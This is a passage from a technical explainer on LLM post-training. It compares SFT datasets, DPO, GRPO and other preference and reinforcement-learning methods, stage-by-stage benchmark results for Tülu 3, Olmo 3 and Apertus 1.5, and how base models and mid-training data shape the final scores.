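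| SFT data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 41.74 | 31.13 | – |
| Orca (an older collection) | – | 47.72 | 32.42 | – |
| Tülu | 939,000 | 50.32 | 35.16 | 51.89 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 51.38 | 35.49 | 52.96 |
| Tülu and SmolTalk merged | 1.98 million | 50.74 | 35.73 | – |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.62 | 35.89 | 53.08 |

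*Average scores on 14 benchmarks, from Djuhera and colleagues.*

TuluTalk has the highest average in every column. It beats Tülu by 1.30 points on Llama and 0.73 on SmolLM2, but it beats SmolTalk by only 0.24 on Llama. Random seeds alone produced differences of about that size in the Tülu team's 8B runs, though on other benchmarks. In the trial on smaller samples, SmolTalk was ahead by 0.33. It seems fairest to call TuluTalk and SmolTalk tied on Llama, though TuluTalk used less data.

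TuluTalk kept most of its lead over Tülu after DPO, but its lead over SmolTalk halved. Djuhera and colleagues trained the three Llama models further with DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data, and each gained about 1.5 points. TuluTalk's lead over Tülu fell from 1.30 to 1.19 points, and its lead over SmolTalk fell to 0.12. TuluTalk beat SmolTalk on ten of the 14 benchmarks before DPO and on six afterward. The DPO results cover only Llama, so they don't show what would happen on the smaller base model.

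Djuhera and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. The results partly support this, since the merged collection has more than twice as many examples as TuluTalk and did worse on both base models. But the two collections differ in their balance of tasks as well as their ratings. To isolate the effect of quality, one would also want a run on 808,000 randomly chosen examples with TuluTalk's balance of tasks, which the published comparisons don't include.

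When comparing same-sized models, whether a model has been post-trained can matter much more than which recent dataset was used. Fine-tuning Llama on any of three recent collections (Tülu, SmolTalk or TuluTalk) raised the base model's average by 8.6 to 9.9 points, while the choice among the three changed that average by at most 1.3 points. The contrast is clearer on IFEval, where the base model scored 12.5 and all three fine-tuned versions scored between 74 and 75. The version trained on Orca reached only 57.7.

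Scores on some individual benchmarks differ more than the averages do. After DPO, the model trained on Tülu scored 20.9 on MATH, compared with 13.5 for TuluTalk and 12.6 for SmolTalk. A team that mainly wanted mathematical ability would therefore have chosen Tülu, even though it had the lowest overall average. Fine-tuning can also lower a score. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's base model scored 46.5, the SmolTalk version 45.5 and the Tülu version 39.1.

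The base model also limits what post-training can achieve. SmolLM2 scored 1.8% on HumanEval after training on each of the three recent collections, while Llama scored between 54.5% and 58.5%.

These scores are not safe to combine with the Tülu team's own. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the Tülu data scored 31.5 on MATH in Lambert and colleagues and 12.3 in Djuhera and colleagues, although both used the same base model, dataset and main training settings. The most likely reason is a difference in evaluation. A reader comparing scores across the two papers could mistake this 19-point gap for an effect of the recipe.

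### Two reasoning recipes on Qwen2.5-7B

OpenThinker3 7B and OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B, both from 2025, seem to allow a newer comparison of two recipes on one starting model. Both derive from Qwen2.5-7B, so they share its size and pretraining. They were trained to write out long reasoning, which the Llama recipes above did not emphasize.

The two models may not have started from exactly the same checkpoint. OpenThoughts' model card, *OpenThinker3-7B*, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base, which Alibaba had already post-trained. NVIDIA's current card, *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B*, lists plain Qwen2.5-7B, but an earlier version, *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B Overview*, listed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the earlier version was right, this is a clean comparison of two recipes, but if the current one is right, OpenThinker3 also had Alibaba's post-training.

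The recipes differ in scale. OpenThinker3 was trained on OpenThoughts3, a collection of 1.2 million examples from the project described in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA used only SFT, on 5 million answers to mathematics, code and science problems generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with 671 billion parameters. It also included some existing data on instruction following and tool use.

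In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, OpenReasoning-Nemotron scored 73.1 on AIME 2025 and OpenThinker3 scored 57.2, a difference of nearly five problems out of 30. The order reversed on IFEval, where OpenThinker3 scored 51.7 and OpenReasoning-Nemotron scored 42.5. OpenThinker3 also led on ZebraLogic and AlpacaEval, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron led on MMLU. The two were almost level on MATH and IFBench.

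NVIDIA's recipe did better at competition mathematics and worse at following simple instructions, so neither recipe is better overall. The larger collection and the very large teacher are both plausible reasons for the AIME lead, but they changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

The uncertainty about which checkpoint NVIDIA started from matters most for IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7 on this benchmark in tests by Lambert and colleagues. OpenThinker3, which was built on that model, scored 23 points lower in later tests by Ettinger and colleagues. The two evaluations differ, but a drop that large suggests that training on long reasoning weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. If NVIDIA also started from the Instruct version, its recipe weakened that ability even more. If it started from the base model, which had no such ability to lose, part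 of OpenThinker3's nine-point lead may come from Alibaba's post-training.

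## Find which stage or algorithm makes the difference

Once a comparison on one base model has traced a gap to the recipe, researchers can look for the part of the recipe that caused it. Some developers release a checkpoint after every stage, which shows how the scores changed from one stage to the next. These changes can't always be credited to the algorithm, because a new stage usually also brings new data and sometimes a new teacher. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers can swap one algorithm for another while keeping the model and the data the same.

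### What DPO does with one pair

DPO looks at how far training has moved the log-probability of each answer in a pair. Each change is the log-ratio log(π/π₀) between the model in training and its frozen copy, so the DPO loss given earlier amounts to

−log σ( β × [ change for the better answer − change for the worse answer ] )

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so it is tiny and easier to handle as a logarithm.

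Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved two answers as follows.

| Answer | Log-probability, frozen copy | Log-probability, model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | −40 | −38 | +2 |
| Worse | −35 | −36 | −1 |

*Invented numbers.*

loss = −log σ( 0.1 × [2 − (−1)] ) = −log σ(0.3) = −log 0.574 = 0.55

The loss started at −log 0.5, or 0.69, when both changes were zero, so the model has made some progress. It still gives the worse answer about seven times the probability of the better one, down from about 150 times. The loss doesn't reflect this remaining gap, because it depends only on how far each answer's probability has moved from the frozen copy's. It would also be 0.55 if the log-probability of the better answer had fallen by 2 and that of the worse one by 5. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the better answer.

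How strongly a pair updates the weights depends on one minus the output of σ. This value is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in the example, and 0.05 once the two changes differ by 30. A larger β makes it fall sooner, which keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Without this division, an answer can build up a large log-ratio just by being long. The normalised values are much smaller, so β has to be larger, and Tülu 3 used 5. Two recipes that both list "DPO" can therefore have β values that differ fifty-fold without one limiting change from the starting model fifty times as strongly.

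### What GRPO does with a group of answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the usual name for the group comparison that Olmo 3 uses. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is +0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation (0.43 here), which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The advantages then become an update in three steps:

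1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.
2. A cap keeps the update small. For each token, training maximises min( ρA, clip(ρ)A ), where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds ρ between, for example, 0.8 and 1.2. With A at 0.75, the token contributes 0.75 when ρ is 1 and 0.90 when ρ is 1.2, and raising its probability further earns nothing.
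3. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The credit is crude. If a correct answer contains a faulty step, training reinforces the faulty step too.

Groups in which every answer gets the same mark give the model nothing to learn from, so the method works better on a model that is already somewhat competent. If a model had a 20% chance of solving each problem, about 41% of its groups of four answers would be all wrong or all right. At a 31% chance, that share falls to about 24%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the share is usually higher.

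Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO has the same kind of cap, but it trains a second network to predict the expected reward instead of taking the mean of a group. Both methods make an answer more likely if its reward is higher than expected.

### Scores after each stage

Lambert and colleagues released Tülu 3 after each of its three stages.

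| | 8B: SFT | + DPO | + RLVR | 70B: SFT | + DPO | + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
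| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

*Scores from Lambert and colleagues.*

At 8B, DPO accounted for 4.1 of the 4.5 points that the model gained after SFT. More than two fifths of the DPO gain came from AlpacaEval, which is unsurprising because DPO trains on a judge's preferences. The average of the other tests, excluding safety, still rose by 3.4 points, and DPO improved mathematics as well as style.

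Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's average by only 0.4 points, mostly through gains on the kinds of task it had trained on. Its prompts came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from instructions like IFEval's. The team also picked the final 8B checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval, which slightly inflates those two gains. This stage used by far the most compute, taking 65 hours on eight GPUs compared with ten hours for DPO. At 70B it left the average unchanged. At 405B it raised the average from 79.6 to 80.7 and MATH from 59.9 to 67.3, after DPO had lowered MATH by 3.5 points.

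At 8B, the safety score fell during both DPO and reinforcement learning, from 93.1 to 85.5 overall, but the average across all skills rose, so comparing only averages would miss the drop. The data seems to matter more here than the stage. Removing the safety examples from the 8B SFT data lowered the safety score by 18 points, to 74.7, and left most other skills roughly unchanged. That is more than twice the combined drop from the two later stages.

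Reinforcement learning contributed much more in Olmo 3 32B Think. Ettinger and colleagues report an AIME 2025 score of 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after DPO, 72.5 after reinforcement learning and 78.1 after a longer run of it. DPO added more than twice as many points as the shorter run of reinforcement learning, but with the longer run, reinforcement learning supplied 7.4 of the 11.9 points gained after SFT. The ranking of the two stages therefore depended on how long the developers ran reinforcement learning. MMLU scores barely changed, as one would expect if these stages mainly train reasoning and the model learned its facts earlier.

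### Apertus 1.5 changes the order

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both put DPO before reinforcement learning, so their checkpoints can't show whether DPO gains more because it comes first. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the Apertus 1.5 models, from a group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. These models went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. The 8B model had one more short stage, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In SDPO, a judge model criticises an answer based on a published charter of values. The 8B model then learns to match the probabilities it gives when that criticism is in its input.

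| Checkpoint | Average of 37 development tests | Average of 6 held-out tests | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | AlpacaEval | ToxiGen (toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: SFT | 47.3 | 48.2 | 35.2 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| 8B: + RL | 49.3 | 50.2 | 39.7 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 20.6 | 73.3 |
| 8B: + DPO | 54.8 | 52.6 | 44.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 32.7 | 81.9 |
| 8B: + SDPO | 55.0 | 51.7 | 41.4 | 68.2 | 70.6 | 42.7 | 81.7 |
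| 70B: SFT | 52.2 | 53.2 | 38.0 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 22.6 | 77.7 |
| 70B: + RL | 55.3 | 55.7 | 45.8 | 75.2 | 72.0 | 25.9 | 83.8 |
| 70B: + DPO | 61.2 | 56.4 | 52.8 | 66.7 | 77.2 | 59.4 | 86.8 |

*Scores from Xu and colleagues, with the models' optional thinking mode off. Higher is better on every test.*

DPO again brought the largest rise in the main average, 5.5 points at 8B and 5.9 at 70B, even though it now came after reinforcement learning. Its large share of the gains in Tülu 3 therefore probably did not come only from preceding reinforcement learning. But on the six benchmarks that the developers did not use to choose checkpoints, DPO added 2.4 points at 8B and only 0.7 at 70B, while reinforcement learning added 2.0 and 2.5. These six include no chat or tool-use tests, where DPO gained most. Someone who cares about reasoning and knowledge would therefore rank the stages differently from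 someone who wants a pleasant assistant.

The MMLU scores at 70B suggest that a change in score isn't always a change in knowledge. Reinforcement learning lowered the score by three points, and DPO then raised it by five. Reinforcement learning also cut the average length of the model's chat answers from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO lengthened them again. With thinking mode on, the same reinforcement-learning checkpoint scored 76.6 on MMLU, above the SFT checkpoint's 73.4. The model evidently still knew the answers and may have been reasoning too briefly to reach them.

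The label "DPO" also covers different methods and sources of data. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used preference pairs that were fixed in advance. For Apertus 1.5 8B, Xu and colleagues used online DPO, in which the current model writes 12 answers to each prompt, a 27B judge scores them, and the best and worst become the pair. The 70B model first had a round of ordinary, offline DPO with answers from 24 models of up to 675B parameters, so much of its preference data came from large teachers.

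An experiment on an intermediate 8B checkpoint suggests that those teachers' answers were not essential at that size. Starting from the same SFT model, which averaged 51.4, offline DPO reached 54.0 and online DPO 54.6. Doing one after the other reached 55.4. At 70B the order flipped, and in a similar test from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, offline DPO scored 56.1 and online DPO 55.5. Whether a recipe has a preference stage at all made more difference than which kind it was. (Order-free comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning are rarer, but on IFEval either stage alone gave the 8B model nearly the same gain.)

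Apertus's safety results show a different trend from Tülu 3's. Its score on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises toxic statements, rose steeply through reinforcement learning and DPO. Tülu 3's safety tests mostly measure refusals of harmful requests, so the scores aren't comparable. Apertus also began refusing more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Neither project's results support a general rule that a given stage makes models safer or less safe.

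Xu and colleagues left SDPO out of the 70B release because it seemed to damage the model's mathematical ability. They later found that the last two stages had used inconsistent tokenizer settings. With the settings fixed, training was stable and most capabilities stayed the same. A drop between stages may therefore come from a bug rather than from the new algorithm.

### Eight algorithms under the same conditions

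Stage-by-stage scores can't isolate an algorithm's effect, because the data changes along with the algorithm. Li tried to isolate that effect with about 240 training runs, in a project that cost roughly $700 in computing. All the methods shared one codebase and trained on the 7,473 problems in GSM8K's training set. SFT used the reference solutions, the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers, and the reinforcement-learning methods used fresh answers that a program checked.

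Besides SFT and DPO, the main comparison covered three other preference methods. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever larger one. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. SimPO drops the frozen copy, averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens, and asks the better answer to lead by a set margin, γ:

−log σ( β · [mean log π per token, better − mean log π per token, worse] − γ )

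The remaining three, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of GRPO that weight and cap the tokens in different ways.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – |
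| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – |

*GSM8K scores from Li. A scoring failure distorts the 3B results, which are omitted.*

At 1.5B, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points and SFT by 3.6, though it used about 12 times as much GPU time as SFT. At 0.5B it had no such advantage. Li suggests that the 1.5B model produced enough correct answers for the method to learn from, which is consistent with the calculation of wasted groups above.

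Li also trained 20 versions of DPO at 1.5B parameters, five times each. None did significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8, and SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. These results are a reason for caution about gains reported in papers that introduce a new loss, which often use a different model and dataset from other papers.

Some of the other 19 losses may still be better than plain DPO, even though none showed a significant improvement. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference learning in one loss, averaged 4.1 points more than plain DPO, and DPOP, another variant, averaged 3.9 more. Their p-values were 0.013 and 0.019, but Li required p < 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05 because there were 19 comparisons. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so with five runs each, an equally variable loss would have needed a lead of about six points to pass.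 The experiment can rule out huge gains over plain DPO, but not gains of three or four points.

A fault in the training code also casts doubt on what the five runs measure. It gave every run the same data order whatever its random seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical losses in all five runs. Li fixed the fault and repeated the main 1.5B comparison for five of the methods with three real seeds. The ranking held, so SFT's lead over DPO at that size looks sound.

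SimPO's poor result may be partly due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, so the better answer's mean log-probability per token would have to exceed the worse answer's by 5 to cover the margin. Lambert and colleagues, following earlier work, tried settings that required a lead of only 0.5 or 0.3. Their best SimPO model still scored about three points below its starting model, so poor settings probably don't fully explain Li's result.

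### Why the spread vanished on MATH

At 1.5B parameters, the GSM8K scores of models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO differed by up to 19.3 points. On MATH, the same five models differed by only 0.54 points, from 26.5 for DPO to 27.0 for SFT. That gap is smaller than the standard error of a single score on 5,000 problems, so the MATH ranking is not meaningful. On three general tests of common sense and science, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the starting model's.

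Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task a model trains on. That seems right for this experiment, but the narrow training may be the reason. Every run used only GSM8K problems and a low learning rate. If none of the methods taught the model much about competition mathematics, their results on it could not differ much. Tülu 3's preference data was far broader, and there DPO raised the 8B model's MATH score by ten points.

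A large gap between two same-size models on one benchmark, with similar scores on related ones, suggests that one of them trained on that particular task rather than that it used a generally better algorithm.

### Does size matter far more than the algorithm?

The ranking reversed at 7B. SimPO went from the worst of the preference methods to the best, while SFT, the strongest method at 1.5B apart from SGRPO, gained only 0.6 points. Li attributes the reversal to scale and ranks the factors by effect: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the broad type of training, 9 for learning from fresh rather than stored answers, and 1 for the loss function.

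SimPO's rise depends heavily on the scoring rule. When Li accepted answers in any format, SimPO scored 81.0 at 7B, behind DPO (85.0), IPO (83.1) and KTO (82.5), and just ahead of SFT (80.3). So SimPO mostly taught the 7B model to present its answers in the format the stricter rule required. SFT's fall from near the top to the bottom appears under both rules, so it is more believable than SimPO's rise.

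The 7B runs used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes used full fine-tuning, so size was not the only difference. The comparison of the two methods at 3B doesn't settle what happens at 7B. Every size also used the same learning rate, but Xu and colleagues found that such settings don't always transfer between sizes. The online DPO settings that worked best on their 8B model cut a 70B model's mathematics average from 27.2 to 20.7 and its coding average from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β avoided these drops. An algorithm that seems to stop working at a larger size may therefore only need different settings.

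A more basic problem with the 50 points for size is that Li started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Before the new training, the 0.5B model scored 19.6 and the 7B model 75.8, a gap of 56 points that reflects Alibaba's pretraining and post-training at each size as well as the number of parameters. The study measured how much *further* post-training adds to a finished model, so it can't compare the total effect of post-training with the effect of size.

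Even if the hierarchy is read only as a comparison of choices in further training, its figures depend on which models and losses are compared. The gap between the 1.5B and 7B models is 45 points before further training but 28 between their best trained versions, because the smaller model had more room to improve. The 1-point figure for the loss function fits only the closest relatives of DPO. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO in the large sweep, and at 1.5B GSPO scored 18 points below SGRPO, another form of GRPO. Some of these failures may be due to poor tuning or faulty code, but if they are excluded, the hierarchy compares the effect of choosing among losses that work well with the effect of a fourteenfold change in model size.

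Size almost certainly matters more than small changes to the DPO formula. That doesn't show that size matters more than post-training as a whole, and it doesn't explain a gap between two models of the same size.

### Data, stage or loss function

Two more sets of experiments help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of how developers tune it. Lambert and colleagues took one early Tülu checkpoint, which averaged 55.7, and trained it with several algorithms on the same preference dataset.

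| Algorithm | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

*Scores from Lambert and colleagues.*

Length-normalised DPO scored both highest and lowest, depending on its settings. Its scores varied by 10.5 points, more than twice the gap between the best runs of any two algorithms. It also had the most runs, which makes its win less convincing. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and used 14 times as much compute.

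Xu and colleagues searched more evenly. From one 8B checkpoint, the best of 60 settings of standard DPO gained 4.1 points, and the best of 16 settings of length-normalised DPO gained 5.5. The length-normalised version did better with fewer settings tried, so its 1.4-point advantage may well be real. But six of its 16 settings gave no improvement, so a team that tuned it badly would have done worse than one using standard DPO with decent settings.

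Training settings can change which dataset looks better. Lambert and colleagues trained a 70B model on two preference mixtures. The first scored 1.6 points higher at one learning rate, but the second scored 3.2 points higher at a lower rate. They kept the second mixture and the lower rate.

Data has the largest demonstrated effects. Replacing Tülu 2's SFT data with Tülu 3's added almost 12 points at 8B and nine at 70B, with the algorithm unchanged. Xu and colleagues trained the 8B Apertus on the same conversations with and without written reasoning before the answers. With thinking mode on, the version trained on the reasoning scored seven to 18 points higher on mathematics tests, although its average over all text tests hardly changed. Larger models had written that reasoning, so the gain is partly an effect of using them as teachers. The benefit of good reasoning data also lasted through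 reinforcement learning. When the team started from two SFT checkpoints trained on different data, the one that began ahead in mathematics and reasoning stayed ahead.

These large effects come from replacing outdated data or leaving out something important. Among good recent SFT collections, the gaps in average score that Djuhera and colleagues found were no bigger than the gap between two well-tuned versions of DPO. Data is therefore the best-supported explanation when two same-size models score far apart, especially on one skill. A missing or much shorter stage is also a strong candidate, since adding a preference stage typically raised averages by around four to six points, and Olmo's longer reinforcement learning added nearly six on AIME. The choice of loss function has the weakest support, because well-tuned alternatives mostly scored within a few points of each other in published comparisons.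 Where the gaps were larger, poor settings, answer format or faulty code could often explain them.

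## Keep the recipe and change the base model

Two developers who use the same post-training recipe on different base models could still end up with models that perform very differently. Keeping the recipe and changing the base model shows how much of a gap the base alone can produce. Researchers run this test less often than the reverse, because somebody has to pay for the pretraining and because companies that release base models often keep their post-training data private.

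Base models of about the same size can perform very differently before post-training. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a range of small base models on the same benchmarks. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 76.0 and Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8. To close that gap, a post-training recipe would have to raise Gemma's score by about 42 points more than Qwen's.

### Mid-training blurs the boundary

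Mid-training raised Olmo 3 7B's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 with 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the model's training. The choice of data matters a great deal at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues compared mixes of 100 billion tokens each. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and another instructions and general questions and answers.

| Mid-training mix | Mathematics | Code | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Free-answer questions |
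|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No instructions or general questions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

*Base-model scores from Ettinger and colleagues.*

The models trained on the two skewed mixes had the same size and training length but differed by 33 points in mathematics. The widest gap between the three recipes on Llama 3.1 70B was 21 points on MATH, though the tests aren't the same. The model that did better at mathematics did worse on all three kinds of question answering, so neither mix made a base model that was better at everything.

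The team also trained two versions on the same total number of tokens, one with instructions and worked reasoning in the training data and one without. Including this material raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the scores on every other group of tests by between one and three points.

The term "base model" is therefore a poor guide to how much instruction data a model has already seen. Olmo's base was trained on Tülu 3 examples, so if we gave it and an older base the same post-training recipe, Olmo's lead would partly come from having started on that kind of data earlier. The comparison would still be a fair test of the two base models, but it would not separate the effect of raw-text pretraining from that of instruction data.

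A more extreme case comes from *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on a model called 801-30B-A3B. In its last long stage of pretraining, 15% of 200 billion tokens were records of software agents carrying out tasks. That is about 30 billion tokens, nearly five times the size of the SFT set that followed, which consisted of mathematics, science, code and instruction following. After this light SFT and no reinforcement learning, the model averaged 58.4 on four tests of agent work, including software repair and computer security. None of the similar-sized models in the comparison scored higher, although their developers had given them complete post-training. Anyone who looked only at what came after the base would conclude that a small, ordinary SFT set had beaten several companies' full recipes. (The developers did concentrate their evaluation and tuning on agent tasks, so this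 is their model's best side.)

Instruction data in mid-training can also distort a base model's benchmark scores. Chat models use special markers to show where each turn starts and ends. When the Olmo team included these markers in a trial mix, the model began producing them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to zero, mostly because the scorer could no longer extract the answers. When the team used ordinary text for the same chat layout, the score was 46.0. The team removed both the markers and the layout from the final mix.

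Part of a mid-training gain can also disappear later. Over five rounds of work on the data, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 and the mathematics score from 47.4 to 57.1. The average after SFT rose from 35.2 to 37.3 over the same rounds. The two averages cover different tests, so we can't say how much of the gain remained, but a ten-point lead in base mathematics doesn't guarantee one as large in the finished model's average.

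### Reasoning data in pretraining

NVIDIA ran a much larger version of this experiment, starting from random weights. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8B models on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on ordinary text, code and mathematics. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers. One of these models used a small set of 1.2 million carefully made examples, another used a large and varied set of 336 billion tokens, and the third used both. All four then went through SFT on the small set.

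| Reasoning data in pretraining | Base model | After the same SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

*Average scores from Akter and colleagues. The two columns use different and, after SFT, harder tests.*

With the recipe fixed, differences in pretraining data left a gap of 21 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring models. The model trained on the large set alone and the one trained on both sets were level as base models but 4.3 points apart after SFT, so the small set contributed something that the base tests didn't measure.

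Akter and colleagues then tested whether more SFT could make up for the missing pretraining data. They doubled the SFT data for the model that had none of that data in pretraining, and it averaged 34.0, still 3.3 points below the weakest of the other three models and 17 below the best. Most of the gap with the weakest was in code, where it scored 14.6 against 24.8. It was 2.5 points behind that model in mathematics and slightly ahead in science, 40.7 to 40.0.

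The study's conclusion that later SFT can't fully replace early reasoning data holds for the amounts tested, but those amounts were very unequal. The early reasoning data came to 200 billion tokens, while the doubled SFT set had fewer than ten million examples. Olmo's mid-training added 36 points in mathematics at the end of pretraining, so the advantage may come more from having billions of tokens of such data than from having them early. Training the first model on 200 billion reasoning tokens after its trillion ordinary ones would test this.

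Akter and colleagues also tried other SFT data, so their results can fill a two-by-two table. Their two larger SFT sets, which were of mixed quality, worked much worse than the small one.

| | Mixed-quality SFT data | High-quality SFT data | Gain from better SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data in pretraining | 25.0 | 29.9 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning data in pretraining | 31.4 | 45.0 | 13.6 |
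| Gain from reasoning data | 6.4 | 15.1 | |

*Calculated from Akter and colleagues. The lower row averages three models. The 25.0 assumes that their overall average for the first model covers the same three SFT sets as their average for the others.*

Averaged over the two routes, the base accounts for about 10.7 of the 20 points between the worst and best cells, and the recipe for about 9.3. The interaction is 8.7 points, far more than the difference between those shares, so whichever factor we change second looks larger. If we change the base first, it adds 6.4 points and the recipe then adds 13.6. If we change the recipe first, it adds 4.9 and the base then adds 15.1. A developer who already had the better base models and improved the SFT data would see a gain of 13.6 points and might well attribute all of it to the data, although the same improvement added only about five points on the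 other base.

The gap remained after reinforcement learning. The model with both kinds of reasoning data averaged 56.7 over eight tests, and the one with none averaged 37.9. On AIME 2024 they scored 45.2 and 12.3. Some of the difference may come from how the weaker model gave its answers rather than from reasoning ability. Its average on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell from 47.1 before post-training to 38.9 afterward, while the stronger model's rose from 54.5 to 64.9. Training rarely removes that much knowledge, and the tests before and after used different procedures, so the weaker model may have been failing to finish its answers or to give them in the expected form.

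### Smaller differences between bases

Base models usually differ in subtler ways than 200 billion tokens of worked reasoning. The Puro-2B project gives an idea of what a subtler change does. Luo and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, trained 2B models on consumer graphics cards, and the best one cost under $6,900. Two versions share the first 439 billion tokens and then draw on the same pool of data for another 960 billion. One is trained on that data in random order while the learning rate falls. The other is trained roughly from lower-rated to higher-rated text, with the learning rate held steady near the end and the weights of the last six checkpoints averaged. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of three changes, not the effect of data order alone.

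Luo and colleagues gave both versions the same SFT, with three random seeds.

| Base model | GSM8K after SFT on GSM8K | GSM8K after longer SFT on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| Ordered and averaged | 68.7 | 76.1 |

*Scores from Luo and colleagues.*

Here the recipe is the larger factor. It accounts for an average of 7.3 points of the gap and the base model for 1.9, with an interaction of only 0.25. This is the opposite of what one might expect from NVIDIA's table, because these two base models are much more alike.

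The base model still made a small difference outside mathematics. After SFT on the Tülu 3 data, the ordered version scored 1.17 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks, though it led on only ten of them, and 1.36 points higher on IFEval. The improvement had looked more valuable in pretraining, where the team estimates that the random-order version would have needed 2.4 times the training budget to match the ordered version's base score.

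Even that gap of a point or two could easily be partly luck. The three seeds cover variation in the SFT, but there is only one pretraining run of each kind. When the Olmo team repeated the mid-training of its 32B model with a different seed, the two runs ended 1.3 points apart in mathematics.

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied a practical skill instead of mathematics. They collected 351,000 how-to procedures from web pages and set 7,000 aside as a test. An 8B judge model checks whether a set of instructions contains any flaw that would stop the reader reaching the goal, such as leaving out a legal waiting period. Its verdicts agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this verdict as the reward raised scores by more than ten points on each of three models. Post-training therefore had a large effect, but better base models also consistently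 gave better checkpoints after reinforcement learning.

A stronger base model might simply have memorised more of the web pages used to make the test. Chang and colleagues checked this by adding a large amount of the test material to a 7B model's training data, which raised its score by only three points.

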